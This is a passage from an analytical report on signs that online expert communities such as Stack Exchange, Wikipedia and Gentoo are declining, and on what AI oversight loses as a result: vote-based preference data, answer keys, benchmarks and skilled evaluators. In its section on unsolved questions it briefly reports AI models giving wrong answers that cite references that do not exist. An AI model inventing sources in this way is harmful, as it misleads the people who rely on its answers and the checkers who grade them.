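| Indicator | What a bad reading reveals | How early it comes | How it can mislead |
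|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer retention | Too few people are on the way to becoming experts | Years before experts run short | Different people may be arriving |
| Time to first answer | Answerers can't keep up | Probably before askers give up | Harder questions take longer, and one tireless volunteer can hide a shortage |
| Share of questions unanswered | The same shortage, once it is worse | Later than slow answers | It improves when askers leave |
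| Exit rate of top contributors | The site is losing skill | Little warning, since the loss has begun | Some turnover is normal |
| Dependence on a few people | How much damage one departure would do | Possibly years, but with no date attached | A dependent community can run very well |
| Speed of correcting errors | Whether anyone still maintains the archive | Late for the community, but in time for people who use its archive | Errors that nobody reports don't count |

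The timings are mostly inferences from how such sites work, because few studies have followed an indicator all the way to a collapse.

### Newcomers, answers and corrections

Newcomer retention can fall while the number of contributors holds steady. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. By the second half of 2024, the number of people writing notes had levelled off at about 40,000 a month. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) propose a faster measure, the share of new authors who write a second note within four months, which has also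 been falling. They call it a leading indicator, which is plausible, but nobody can yet check whether a collapse follows.

An even shorter window of two weeks may be enough. On Czech Wikipedia, 22.2% of new editors came back on another day within two weeks and 24.5% within four, according to *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023), so a two-week measure misses few of those who return in the first month. But coming back once doesn't make someone an expert, so a monitor should check the two-week measure against one-year retention when that becomes available.

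Answer times mislead if they leave out questions that never got an answer. Suppose a site answered 90 of 100 questions last year, 50 of them within a day, and this year answered only 50 of 100, as quickly as last year's fastest 50. The average wait for an answer would fall, even though 40 more questions went unanswered. It is safer to report the share of all questions answered within a day and within a month, comparing questions of similar difficulty.

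The share of questions answered can also be misleading. Stack Exchange used it to review new sites, along with similar measures such as answers per question. Based on the counts that Vranić and colleagues give for each site's first 180 days, the Astronomy site that closed had 2.0 answers per question, and the one that survived had 1.5. The closed Literature site had 1.6, and the surviving one had 1.0. In both cases the surviving site had attracted more questions. A site can improve this ratio just by losing askers, so a monitor has to report the number of questions alongside it.

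Departures are hard to interpret because a site has few top contributors. A site that has 40 and normally loses a fifth of them each year would lose eight on average, but any number from three to 13 would be unremarkable. A monitor also has to wait some months before it can tell a departure from a temporary absence.

A monitor should raise an alarm when the backlog of corrections is growing, not just because corrections are slow. Even when Stack Overflow was thriving, over a third of update requests were still open after a year. If the site loses readers, fewer errors will be reported and the backlog will look smaller than it is, so specialists should occasionally test a random sample of old answers. AI tools can widen the gap between how much is written and how much is checked, as WikiVault did on Korean Wikipedia.

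### Dependence on one person in Gentoo

Gentoo is a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers build. When users report bugs, some volunteers remove the duplicates and assign the rest to people who can fix them. *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor* (Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues, 2013) describes a contributor it calls Alice, who gradually took over this sorting from October 2004 until she was doing it almost alone for about four hours a day. While she was active, the median time to a first response was less than a tenth of what it was before she came or after she left.

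The team's centralisation rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that all collaboration passes through one person, even though its response times looked excellent. The researchers also removed Alice from the record and measured the share of contributors still linked in one group. That share fell from about 75% to 30% in two years. This second test is more useful for a monitor because it directly estimates how much a departure would fragment the team.

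The team had already seen what happened when Alice was away. In early 2007 the project suspended her for a couple of weeks after a quarrel, and response times jumped, but nobody reorganised the work. In March 2008 she left without warning, blaming the project's social climate and growing bureaucracy, and unresolved reports began to pile up. *Struggling with change* (Schweitzer, Zingg and Casiraghi, 2022) reports that the team struggled for several years before it could work at a comparable level again. This is a single case, and Zanetti and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the timing of the decline closely fits her departure.

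Other communities may depend just as heavily on a few people without knowing it. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing et al., 2026) studied 464 open-source security projects, sorted into groups that share contributors. Half of the work that crossed from one group to another came from 36 people, or 0.34% of contributors. Most work stays inside a group, so total activity would hardly change if these people left. Replacing them would also take time, because contributors who already had permission to change a project's code had 2.3 times the odds of getting their work accepted there, while experience in many other groups brought no advantage.

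### How one departure can cause others

Suppose members of a forum stay only while at least two of the people they regularly talk to are still there. Six members form a ring, and each talks only to the two beside them. If one leaves, both neighbours have only one contact left, so they leave too, and so on until the ring is empty. Four other members all talk to one another. If one of them leaves, the other three still have two contacts each, so they stay.

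Network researchers describe this with *k*-cores, groups in which everyone has at least *k* ties within the group. The ring is a 2-core in which everyone has exactly two ties, and the group of four is a 3-core. Counting a person's contacts is not enough, because someone with 50 contacts who know nobody else will lose all 50 and then leave as well.

*Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) applied this idea to Friendster, an early social network with 117 million accounts that began to collapse in 2009 and closed in 2011. The researchers counted users who did not belong to a 6-core as at risk. The share of new users at risk passed half before the site had 80 million accounts, and the researchers regard this as a precursor of the collapse.

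The Friendster result is weaker than it looks. The friendship data come from a copy of the site made just before it closed, so people who joined late had had less time to make friends. The cutoff of six was also the median for all users. Since only about 30% of some early groups fell below it, the share in later groups had to be near or above half. By the same measure, Friendster's network was more resilient than that of LiveJournal, a blogging site that was still successful. A *k*-core analysis can therefore estimate how far departures would spread, but it cannot predict whether they will start.

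The connected core of a small expert community is still worth measuring, with repeated exchanges between members counted as ties. On the Data Science site, the core of people who answered one another had shrunk to four by 2024, so a single departure could have ended it.

### Why the same number means different things

Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability*, followed 38 open-source projects for a year. They recorded measures including the number of code changes, the time taken to close bug reports and the number of paid staff. Three projects of different ages, dating from 2002, 2015 and 2019, each had about 300 code changes during the study. The researchers advise against comparing projects by their numbers. They recommend assessing each project individually and combining its figures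 with what its members say about its goals, funding and habits.

The advice is sensible, but the study could not test whether the indicators predict failure, because no project failed. The only one that closed did so as its leader had planned from the start. Instead, the researchers compared old projects with young ones, assuming that some of the young ones would fail later.

Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, had real failures to work with. Software foundations such as Apache and Eclipse take in young projects, then either graduate them or retire them. The researchers trained neural networks to predict which would happen from monthly records of who wrote code and who talked to whom:

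| Model trained on | Tested on | Correct | Correct if it always predicted graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Apache | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| Eclipse | Eclipse | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Apache | Eclipse | 63.3% | 88.2% |

The Apache model performed very well on Apache projects, but on Eclipse projects it did much worse than assuming that every project graduates. These models also used each project's record up to the foundation's decision, so their scores don't measure how early the forecast could have been made.

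One measure, the number of people who took part in discussions both this month and last month, counted towards success in all four sets of projects that Ashok and colleagues studied. In one set, however, its average was zero to four decimal places, so its apparent importance there is hard to believe. The equivalent measure for people writing code counted against success in two of the four sets.

What counts as health depends on a community's purpose. *Are All Successful Communities Alike?* (2019) points out that a political news group needs activity every day, whereas a group of Wikipedia editors may need to keep trained people for years, so it makes sense to compare a community with its own past. But a comparison with a moving average can miss a steady decline. If retention falls by 10% every year, it will always be about 19% below its average for the previous three years. An alarm set to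 go off at 25% below that average would never do so, although retention would be down 65% after ten years. A monitor should therefore also keep a fixed reference from the community's good years.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that someone monitors 1,000 communities, of which 50 will collapse. The monitor catches half of those and has a false alarm rate of 3.6%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
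|---|---|---|---|
| Will collapse | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Will not collapse | about 34 | about 916 | 950 |

Only 25 of the 59 alarms (42%) are correct, even though the monitor raises no alarm for more than 96% of healthy communities. If only ten communities were going to collapse, the monitor would raise five correct alarms and about 36 false ones.

As with the r/place program, false alarms accumulate if the false alarm rate applies to each check. At 3.6% per monthly check, about 338 of the 950 healthy communities would set off at least one alarm within a year, or somewhat fewer if bad months tend to cluster.

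Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers who talk to community members dismissed three-quarters of the false alarms and two of the correct ones, 23 correct alarms and about nine false ones would remain. A reasonable rule might start this review when newcomer retention and one measure of answering both stay well below their usual levels for six months. If a community depends heavily on one person, the review should start immediately, because the degree of dependence doesn't show when that person will leave. Nobody has tested these rules.

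A false alarm wastes money and volunteers' time. If it is public, people may also conclude that the community is finished. A missed collapse can do much more harm, because new experts take years to develop and the community may not recover by itself. More false alarms are therefore acceptable when the community would be harder to replace.

It also depends on the burden of responding. Suppose a response prevents one in five of the collapses that would otherwise happen. If 42% of alarms are right, responding to every alarm prevents a collapse in about 8% of cases, which is worthwhile if the harm from a collapse is at least 12 times the burden of a response. Responding in all 1,000 communities prevents a collapse in only 1% of them, so the harm would have to be 100 times the burden. Harmless measures that take little money or effort may be worthwhile even in every community, with no need for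 an alarm. More burdensome measures need a fairly accurate monitor and evidence that they work.

### Who could run a monitor

Platform owners have the best data, including visits and deleted posts, but they have commercial reasons not to publish bad news. Outsiders can calculate most of the six indicators from posts with dates, edit histories and a stable identifier for each member. Stack Exchange's public archive includes the dates and identifiers, but, as Vranić and colleagues note, it gives votes and reputation only as they stood on the day of release, so an outside monitor would have to save every release. The company can also cut off this supply, as it did when it halted the data dump in 2023.

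X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that scores the notes, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could recalculate the scores. Communities can also monitor themselves. *Exploring Apache Incubator Project Trajectories with APEX* (2022) presents a dashboard where young Apache projects can follow their forecasts and try to correct a downturn. *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects* (2021) describes first steps towards a similar observatory for Wikipedia. In *A Quantitative Study of Social Organisation in Open Source Software Communities* (2012), Zanetti, Sarigöl and colleagues suggest building such indicators into the bug trackers that volunteers already use.

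An independent research group with guaranteed access to the data should probably calculate the indicators. Community members should help interpret them, since they know whether a quiet month is due to a crisis or to exams.

### What could follow an alarm

The best-documented response to an actual loss is Gentoo's. After Alice left, another contributor started a project that recruited more people to sort bugs and wrote down how to do it. The reports improved, and by the end of 2011 about 95% of active contributors belonged to one connected group, but the organiser said that responding to bugs within a day was "still something to work on". The reorganisation might have gone better if it had started during Alice's suspension, when she could still have trained her successors.

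The evidence on keeping newcomers comes mainly from Wikipedia. Its newcomer homepage sets aside simple tasks, such as adding links, and offers harder ones later. Early experiments indicated a benefit, so in a larger randomised trial in 2021, with 244,060 new accounts on 27 Wikipedia editions, the researchers gave the homepage to 80% of newcomers instead of half. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* also summarises a study by Morgan and Halfaker of the Teahouse, where experienced editors help beginners on English Wikipedia. Invited newcomers were more likely to make at least one edit three to four weeks after registering, and more likely to make at least five edits between two and six months after. This is encouraging, but six months is too short to show that anyone became an expert. A question-and-answer site that still receives easy questions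 could try something similar by reserving some of them for new answerers.

No published study seems to have tested whether paying people to maintain an expert community prevents its collapse. About 41% of the project leaders who answered the final survey by Yehudi and colleagues had grant funding, and 62% wanted more. Some of the oldest projects had received no grants during the study, so money is evidently not essential to survival. It might still help fill a specific gap, since Alice's work amounted to a half-time job.

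Sharing licensing income with contributors is also untested. Stack Overflow's 2024 partnership with OpenAI led to protests over the use of members' work, and Pang and colleagues warn that a platform's efforts to make money can damage the sense of give and take that volunteers rely on. Sharing the income might settle the protesters' grievance, or it might make answering feel like badly paid work. Non-monetary rewards don't reliably keep people contributing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared authors whose first Community Note scored just above the threshold for publication with those whose first note fell just short, and found no clear sign that publication led people to write more.

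A community can also move to another host, as some Stack Overflow members did after the moderators' strike, but no study seems to have measured how well such moves work. The nearest evidence is that the Astronomy, Economics and Literature sites on Stack Exchange all closed and then succeeded at a second attempt, three to seven years after the first began. We can infer little about today's odds from these cases, because Vranić and colleagues chose the subjects for having a later attempt that survived, and all three restarts came before chatbots. The *k*-core example suggests that a migration has the best chance while a connected core still exists, because members who move as a group keep the contacts they would lose by leaving one at a time.

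## What oversight loses when checked public answers stop accumulating

When a community stops answering questions, its archive remains, so oversight keeps the old answers and loses only the future ones. How much this matters depends on whether developers use the archive as training text or as an answer key for checking a model's output. A mistake in one training document may do little harm if most of the others are right, but a mistake in an answer key makes every correct answer to that question count as wrong.

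### Votes as preference data

Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit reached oversight through reward models, programs that score AI answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. A developer shows the program a question with two answers and trains it to give the better-liked answer the higher score. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the program's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first answer is

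1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Researchers have used community data for this since at least 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* drew on Stack Exchange, selected Reddit groups and Wikipedia's edit histories. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used upvotes on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, and *VPO* (2024) used a Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes. These were research projects, several with small models, so they don't show that today's chatbots depend on votes.

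Better evidence comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained the same model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three sites. They then tested how often it picked the answer that chatbot users had preferred, and how often it picked the correct answer to questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming:

| Source of votes | Picked the preferred answer | Picked the correct answer |
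|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Stack Exchange was the best source, but guessing would score 50%, so its votes alone are a weak guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues then trained larger models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs to prepare them for training on other preference data. Adding this step to Qwen's own training process raised scores on the company's internal tests by 4% to 8%. So at least one major developer still found community votes useful in 2025.

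Old votes may remain useful for this purpose. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well on general preferences as one trained on the whole network, which suggests that much of what it learned was what a good explanation looks like, and that changes slowly. New votes are too few to replace the old ones. If every question on Stack Overflow produced one usable pair, the site would need nearly 1,300 years to produce 15 million pairs at its September 2026 pace.

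Developers can also collect preferences from their own users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the program that chose which GPT-5 model would answer a question learned partly from how often users preferred a response.

### Wikipedia as an answer key

Wikipedia has a more direct role in checking. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that splits a long answer into short statements and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. If a biography contains 20 statements and Wikipedia supports 17, it scores 85%. The score measures agreement with the source, not truth, and doesn't account for what the answer leaves out. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes another weakness. A paragraph that confuses people with the same name can score 100%, because Wikipedia supports each statement as a fact about one of the people.

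By August 2025 OpenAI had kept the method's questions but replaced the fixed source with web search. One of its models listed the claims in each answer, and copies of that model looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a similar grader, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) still reports factual errors found by a grader with web access.

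Web search makes checking less dependent on any one community, but somebody still has to publish the answer. A grader checking a biography will probably find Wikipedia, and one checking a claim about a new programming tool may find the maker's documentation. If the tool has a fault that nobody has described in public, the grader can only mark a claim about it unsure or trust a page that is wrong. OpenAI doesn't say which sites its graders rely on, so nobody outside the company can measure how much they use expert communities.

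Some current tests still come from Wikipedia. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Wikipedia also still supplies training material. *AFCS* (2026) extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million articles, and 94.1% of the facts in a sample its authors checked were correct. An error rate of 6% may be acceptable in training, but in an answer key it would hide most of the difference between a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time.

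### Unsolved questions as a test

A benchmark is a set of questions for comparing AI models. Most benchmarks need known answers, but Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built one from 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions. They started with about three million from 80 sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. AI models removed the vague and easy ones, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

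Votes helped identify hard questions. A question may lack an answer because it is hard or because nobody cared about it, but if many people have voted for it, difficulty is the more likely reason. On a site with few readers, hard questions also get few votes, so this method stops working.

Nie and colleagues had no answer key for the unsolved questions, so they tested several combinations of AI checkers on difficult questions with known answers. The most precise combination accepted only a quarter of the correct answers, and only 40% of the answers it accepted were correct. On the unsolved questions, 144 AI answers passed a similar automated check. Experts or the original askers examined 91 of them and found that ten were correct. Wrong answers often cited references that didn't exist. Newer models should be better at both solving and checking, but the study shows that, besides questions,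 the community contributed people who could recognise a solution, including some of the askers.

A shortage of questions is less urgent. The filters left 7,685 candidate questions before the final selection, enough for 15 benchmarks of the same size, although newer models may already solve many of them.

### Answers that go out of date

People can still use an old archive to check facts that don't change. A proof posted on a mathematics site in 2012 is as valid now as it was then, but an answer about software, law or medicine may hold only for a particular version, country or year. The archive has no answers about a program released or a law passed after people stopped contributing.

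*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark that draws on older datasets. One question asks which country has the most people, and the answer key lists China, although by 2025 the correct answer was India. A model that has learned only from older text therefore scores higher on this question than one that answers "India".

Outdated answers in a test's key can reverse a ranking of models. By July 2025, 28% of SelfAware's answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. If 100 such questions were graded with that key, a model that knew every current answer would score 72, while a model whose knowledge ended when the key was written would score 100.

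The outdated share was between 24% and 37% for three other benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues also report 64% for a fifth, BoolQ, but this is hard to believe because BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, and even random guesses would contradict the key only half the time. All five figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used an automated search to find the current answers, and most mistakes by the search would make a good answer look outdated. Reviewers judged that the search had reported its evidence correctly in about 90% of cases.

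The search covered Wikipedia first and the wider web only if Wikipedia had nothing suitable. Developers can therefore repair an ageing benchmark with fairly little effort as long as volunteers keep Wikipedia current. If the volunteers stopped, developers would have to find another source for each answer.

How quickly answers go out of date depends on the subject. Nettasinghe and Zhao cite a median of 5.8 years for clinical guidelines to become obsolete and assume that half of software answers become obsolete within 2.5 years. At those rates, five years after an archive stopped growing, about 55% of its guidelines and 25% of its software answers would still be current. Although the software rate was not measured, software answers very probably go out of date faster than medical guidelines.

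### Machine-written text in the answer key

If AI systems write the missing answers, an answer key drawn from the archive may contain the same mistakes as the models it is used to check. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 facts right, which would score 90% against a perfect key. If 50 of its 100 errors have entered the archive and been copied into the key, it will score 95%. A model that got those 50 facts right would lose marks for them.

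The same circularity can arise with human errors if a model learns from the same source that is later used to grade it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text, which other AI models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers then tested how well their models recalled facts from those articles. This is a reasonable test of memory, but it can't detect an error in an article, because a model that repeats the error is marked correct.

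Machine-written text can also damage training. *It's All Training* cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, on model collapse, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Rare facts are the most vulnerable. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new documents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning the fact. The chance that none of them does is 37%. If the next model learns only from the new documents, it can't recover a fact that has disappeared. After five such rounds, the chance that the fact is gone is 73%.

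The standard reply, which *It's All Training* credits partly to Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), is that developers can prevent much of this damage by keeping human-written data in the mix. In the example, if every model also trained on the original 1,000 documents, each model's training data would include the fact at least once. The reply is convincing for existing knowledge, but retained documents can't contain facts discovered after they were written, so they don't replace the new answers that a community has stopped producing.

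Checking AI answers against Stack Overflow has a similar problem. A copy of the site from before November 2022 contains no ChatGPT errors, but nothing about software released later. A newer copy covers more but is less independent of the models. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers should limit the problem, although Han and colleagues note that enforcement has been imperfect. Regular editing may also help, since Liu found no rise in typical AI vocabulary on the most heavily edited Stack Exchange sites.

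A deteriorating archive does not make collapse inevitable. In one of Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations, an AI model keeps improving through feedback from its users while the quality of the archive falls. Developers would then have a worse standard for checking the improved model. The simulation is optimistic because it assumes that feedback is equally useful however little the users know.

The speed of the cycle may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn across different settings. Systems trained on a single topic do better than one system for all topics, which is an argument for keeping specialist archives separate.

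### What could replace public answers

Developers have several alternatives to a public archive, and each suits different subjects:

| Substitute | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Programs whose correct output is known | Finds only the faults that the tests cover |
| Proof checkers | Mathematics in a formal language | Can't tell whether the formal statement matches the original question |
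| Official documentation | New software versions and current laws | Often omits unexpected faults and how rules work in practice |
| Licensed data | Subjects that an archive already covers | Adds nothing new if people have stopped writing |
| Commissioned answers | Subjects with experts who will work for pay | Covers only what the client thought to ask |
| Private chat logs | Everyday problems where users notice a failure | Misses errors that users can't recognise |

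The loss of public answers matters least where a program can check the answer. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof, so nobody needs votes to confirm that the proof is correct. Running code is less conclusive because tests can miss the inputs that cause errors. One test with the right number would have exposed the bug in Lundblad's much-copied Java answer. An AI system can now try thousands of inputs in seconds, which makes it less likely that such bugs are missed, if somebody has specified the correct output.

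Documentation is the natural source for a new software version because it can appear on release day. But it describes how the software should behave, and people often post on a forum because the software is behaving differently. Similarly, the text of a law may not settle how a tax office will treat an unusual case.

Licensing gives a developer reliable access to an archive but doesn't keep the archive growing. OpenAI's partnership with Stack Overflow began in 2024, and the number of new questions on the site has fallen by more than 90% since the end of that year.

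Commissioned questions can be very good. OpenAI tests its models' knowledge of laboratory work with 350 virology problems from the organisation SecureBio. Virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed them. Each problem has four to ten statements, and a model must select exactly the true ones, so a random selection has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. A developer could commission similar sets in other fields, but would have to decide in advance which problems to cover, whereas public communities also collect problems that no developer would have thought of.

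Chat logs capture far more unexpected problems than any forum does. One of OpenAI's tests in August 2026 used conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. This method works well when users can see that something is wrong, for example because a program crashes, but badly for errors like a mistaken dose of medicine that looks plausible, which most patients would have no reason to flag.

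The hardest answers to replace are about new, practical problems that no program can test and no official source describes. Stack Overflow still receives some questions about such problems, but far fewer than before.

### When outsiders cannot correct the record

If a benchmark's answers are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Keeping the answers private avoids this, but then only the owner can find and correct mistakes in them.

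El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, notes that Wikipedia has a public edit history and a "citation needed" tag for unsupported statements, which appeared on more than 604,000 pages in June 2025. Errors can still go unnoticed on a public site. An invented Aboriginal god survived on Wikipedia for nine years, and an article about a fictional war survived for about five. But once somebody found these hoaxes, any editor could remove them, and anyone who had used the articles could learn that they were false.

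Outsiders have no such opportunity with a private answer key. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI published its exact grading instructions for the public benchmarks, so other researchers could repeat the test and dispute the marks. For private ChatGPT conversations, they have to accept OpenAI's judgement that its grader was usually right when the grader and people disagreed. A developer could reduce this problem without publishing the key by letting independent specialists inspect a random sample.

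Outsiders also know less than they used to about what models are trained on. In August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI listed three sources of training data: public web pages, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, mentions only "diverse datasets". None of these descriptions shows whether the training data still includes answers or votes from expert communities.

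## What oversight loses when fewer people can judge AI output

An answer key covers only questions somebody has already settled. For the rest, developers need evaluators to write test questions and scoring guides, compare rival answers, and review code and proofs. Evaluators also investigate failures, for example by working out whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose because it used an outdated guideline or made an arithmetic error. All this work requires people who can recognise a good answer without help.

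### Where developers find evaluators

Developers now buy much of this work from companies that hire experts by the hour. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, says the company has recruited more than a million people. *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (Fortson, 2025) reports that Surge pays between $20 and $500 an hour, depending on the skill. One recruit, a 25-year-old who had planned to become a professor, writes mathematics problems for AI systems, and her first problem ran to more than 40 pages. A rival, Mercor, claims to pay more than 30,000 experts an average of $95 an hour, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. They include doctors, engineers and lawyers who write the scoring guides that developers use to grade answers.

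The market is growing fast. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. If Mercor still paid $95 an hour and spent all its revenue on pay, $3 billion would buy about 32 million hours of work a year, equivalent to about 16,000 full-time workers. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that American universities alone had about 796,300 graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2025. A general shortage of educated people therefore looks unlikely, although a narrow speciality could still run short.

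These companies recruit mainly through universities and workplaces. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* says that Handshake draws on its job network for students and graduates, and Turing on its existing technical workforce. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, mention lawyers, medical doctors and people with PhDs, whose credentials cannot be earned on an online forum.

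The only evidence found of a link to a public community is Fortson's remark calling MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians, a "happy hunting ground" for Chen. Fortson doesn't say how many people Surge found there, and Surge also built an automated system to search the world for astrophysicists, poets and chemists. Most of MathOverflow's members presumably learned their mathematics at university, so the forum would have helped Surge find skilled people but wouldn't have trained them.

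If evaluators come from universities, hospitals and law firms, Stack Overflow could close without much effect on who grades chatbots. This is a serious objection to the idea that oversight depends on online expert communities. Programming is the most likely exception, since many programmers are partly self-taught. A company that supplies evaluators could easily check by asking them where they learned their subject and whether they have ever answered questions in public, then comparing how well those who have and those who haven't grade chatbots.

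Paid marketplaces can use a great deal of expertise while passing little of it on to anyone they haven't hired. When a contractor corrects a chatbot, usually only the client sees the correction, whereas in a public community such as Stack Overflow, a beginner can read one member's correction of another and learn from it.

### Whether communities produce the skill that oversight needs

The argument that a shrinking community harms oversight depends on three claims: that communities train people and make their skill visible, that oversight needs this skill, and that fewer newcomers today mean fewer evaluators later.

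The claim that taking part in these communities trains experts is plausible but poorly tested. Some askers go on to answer questions, but many active members of Stack Overflow began by answering, so they must have arrived with some skill. People who enjoy answering may also be those who would have become experts anyway. To separate training from selection, a researcher would have to compare the later skill of similar people who did and didn't take part, and no published study appears to have done so.

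It is easier to believe that communities reveal skill. A few hundred public answers show how a person reasons and whether they admit mistakes, which a degree doesn't. An employer can learn some of this from a test, though, and Surge measures the quality of its contractors' work.

Communities may also connect people across subjects. On the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites that Du and colleagues studied, members' exchanges became more confined to separate clusters after ChatGPT's release, according to SmarterArticles. The Cooking and Travel sites lost about 40% of their activity but kept their structure. If a model gives a chemist bad statistical advice, the person investigating may need to know both a chemist and a statistician, and is less likely to meet both in a divided community. This is an inference from the network's structure, since the study didn't measure anyone's ability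 to investigate failures.

The need for skilled judges is better established. In the benchmark of unsolved questions, experts or the original askers found that most of the AI answers they examined were wrong, although an automated check had passed them. Mercor's revenue nearly quadrupled in ten months while AI models improved rapidly, which suggests that developers still can't automate all the judging. Some of that revenue is for training material rather than checking, so it only partly reflects demand for evaluators.

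### How long a shortage would take to appear

The third claim, that fewer newcomers mean fewer evaluators, is true in the long run if nothing else changes, but the effect is slow. Suppose that expert careers in some field average 15 years and that the number of new experts suddenly halves. If every expert has the same chance of leaving in any given year, the share of the original stock left after *t* years is

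0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−*t*/15).

| Years after entry halves | Experts left |
|---|---|
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 63% |
| Eventually | 50% |

If everyone worked for exactly 15 years instead, the stock would fall to 83% after five years and 67% after ten. Training delays the decline further, as it did on the invented site that lost its newcomers. If experts take five years to train, the stock doesn't fall to 86% until year ten.

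The number of experts recovers more slowly than it declines. If entry returned to normal after five years at half the usual rate, the number would rise from 86% to only 90% of its original level over the next five years, because normal entry closes the gap only as older experts retire. Waiting for a visible shortage of evaluators would therefore delay action by years.

American graduate education shows the same delay on a small scale. Quinn reports that the number of new full-time students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025, while the total number of graduate students in these fields fell by only 2.7%, from roughly 818,100 to 796,300. The number of master's students fell by 5% to 481,200, which accounts for the whole drop, so the number of other graduate students, mostly doctoral students, held steady or rose slightly. Doctoral students are more likely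 than master's students to become judges of advanced work, so the 10% figure probably exaggerates the threat to oversight.

Computing has lost more students. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), so this isn't part of a general decline. AI is probably one of several causes, since The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also points to affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

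By the same formula, even a lasting 18% fall in the number of new experts would leave 91% of the stock after ten years. The true effect may be smaller, because the students put off by a weak job market are often the least committed to the subject. Enrolment matters more because the objection about recruitment depends on it. If universities produce the evaluators, the decline of Stack Overflow is harmless only as long as universities keep producing them.

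Working for an employer is another route to expertise, and AI could narrow that one too. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise a model by Ide in which firms automate their entry-level tasks, so novices have fewer chances to learn from experts at work. If AI can reduce the number of public questions, computing students and junior jobs at once, one route may not make up for the loss of another.

### Whether experts keep their skill

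The formula assumes that experts stay as good as they were. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this with a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. They measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share of these examinations with an adenoma found fell from 28.4% before hospitals introduced AI assistance to 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

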